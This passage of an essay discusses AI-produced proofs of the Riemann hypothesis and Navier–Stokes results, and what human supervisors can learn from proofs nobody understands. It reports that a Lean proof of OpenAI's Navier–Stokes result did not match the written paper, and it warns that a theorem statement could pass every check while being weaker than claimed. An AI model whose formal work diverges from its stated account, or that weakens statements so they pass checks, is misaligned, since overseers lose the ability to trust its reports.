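The original's length was a poor guide to how many ideas it contained. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code. The rest built tools for it, including a lot of established theory that mathlib lacked. But that 6.6% is still more than a million of the 17 million lines, about 15 times the length of the entire compact version. Volunteers who tried deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, so nearly all the shortening came from rewriting. Alpöge had never tried to be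 brief. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as betting that "most is unnecessary in the end".

Most of the objects in the proof are familiar to specialists. Besides theta lifts, it uses Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, both of which also appear in Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes the reaction of the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The newest parts seem to be the long chain of lifts and its use in place of repeated zeros.

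People have understood one half of the proof sooner than the other. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements without proving them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation that also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. By early December, mathematicians had readable explanations of why the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not of why the bound is true. If the proof contains an important new concept, it is probably in the part that people have yet to explain. Mathematicians are keen to understand the proof, and *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths, 2026) reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

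### Old connections, hidden concepts or new theory

The overhang explains much of this record. The Navier–Stokes proofs followed strategies that experts already had, and the Riemann proof joined parts of number theory that few people know equally well. But the overhang also grew during the autumn. OpenAI's Siegel argument was new in October, and by November it had helped Alpöge find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems can evidently add to the stock of useful ideas as well as use it up, at least when a person sees how to use a result.

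The proofs may also contain new concepts that nobody has named, since a new idea doesn't have to arrive as a definition, as Erdős's coin tosses show. A possible example is Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026, which produced a new result about how many of the zeros have real part ½. Anthropic presented this result as a sign that AI can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas. According to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then confirmed the progress with a more intuitive approach and went further. He compared Claude's work to digging up an ancient treasure with big machines, while people dig carefully because they want to know how it came to be there. His work shows that an AI result can lead a person to a better explanation, but he used a different approach, so Claude may not have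 had the idea that made it intuitive.

Poor writing makes it hard to find the concepts hidden in a proof. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She criticizes OpenAI for spreading 372 results over 719 files in October without properly crediting the ideas in them. Nobody can easily count the new concepts in such a collection. The Riemann proof should be easier to study, because Sernau's team also released a documented edition of about 300,000 lines. If many parts of that proof used a definition with no counterpart in the literature, that would be good evidence of a new concept.

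The autumn's results don't establish the most ambitious interpretation, that AI systems now build theory. They do make it less certain than it was in mid-2026 that no AI has built a substantial new framework. The chain of theta lifts is the best candidate for such a framework, because it seems to offer something number theorists had wanted, a version of repeated zeros for whole numbers. It would look much more like a framework if people used it to solve problems it was not designed for. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a still broader form of the hypothesis, but that is closely related to the original problem. So far, the record fits Bessis's suggestion that AI may surpass people at solving problems long before it is adequate at building concepts.

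### What a supervisor gains from a proof nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and use elsewhere. The two used to go together because nobody could write a very long valid proof without understanding its main ideas, but AI systems can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible.

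A logical proof alone is still very useful. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". They can now drop that condition without knowing anything about theta lifts, just as they can use a lemma without reading its proof.

The supervisor does have to understand the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines that state the theorems in Alpöge's release. The statement about the zeta function was already in mathlib, but the release supplied its own statements about related functions. Some of these functions contain a factor such as 1 − 1/2ˢ, which is zero at s = 0 and at evenly spaced points directly above and below it. The theorem must therefore cover only zeros with real part greater than 0, because it would be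 false if it included those with real part equal to 0. Leaving out too many zeros would be more dangerous for a supervisor, because the theorem could be true and pass every check but be weaker than people thought.

A readable explanation is not enough either. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A supervisor who read the paper and relied on the Lean check would have verified a different argument from the one they read. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had found problems in it.

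Tao regards solving a famous problem as "only a proxy goal" for understanding. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil Navier–Stokes as a source of further advances. A supervisor who only wants to know whether a theorem is true could ignore this concern. But many of the questions that made Christiano look for ways to supervise AI have no exact statement for a computer to check. Someone deciding whether to build a particle accelerator designed by an AI system wants to know whether it will work safely and what could go wrong. If the reasons it would work or fail depend on an unfamiliar concept, the supervisor needs somebody to explain that concept before smaller questions about the design will help much.
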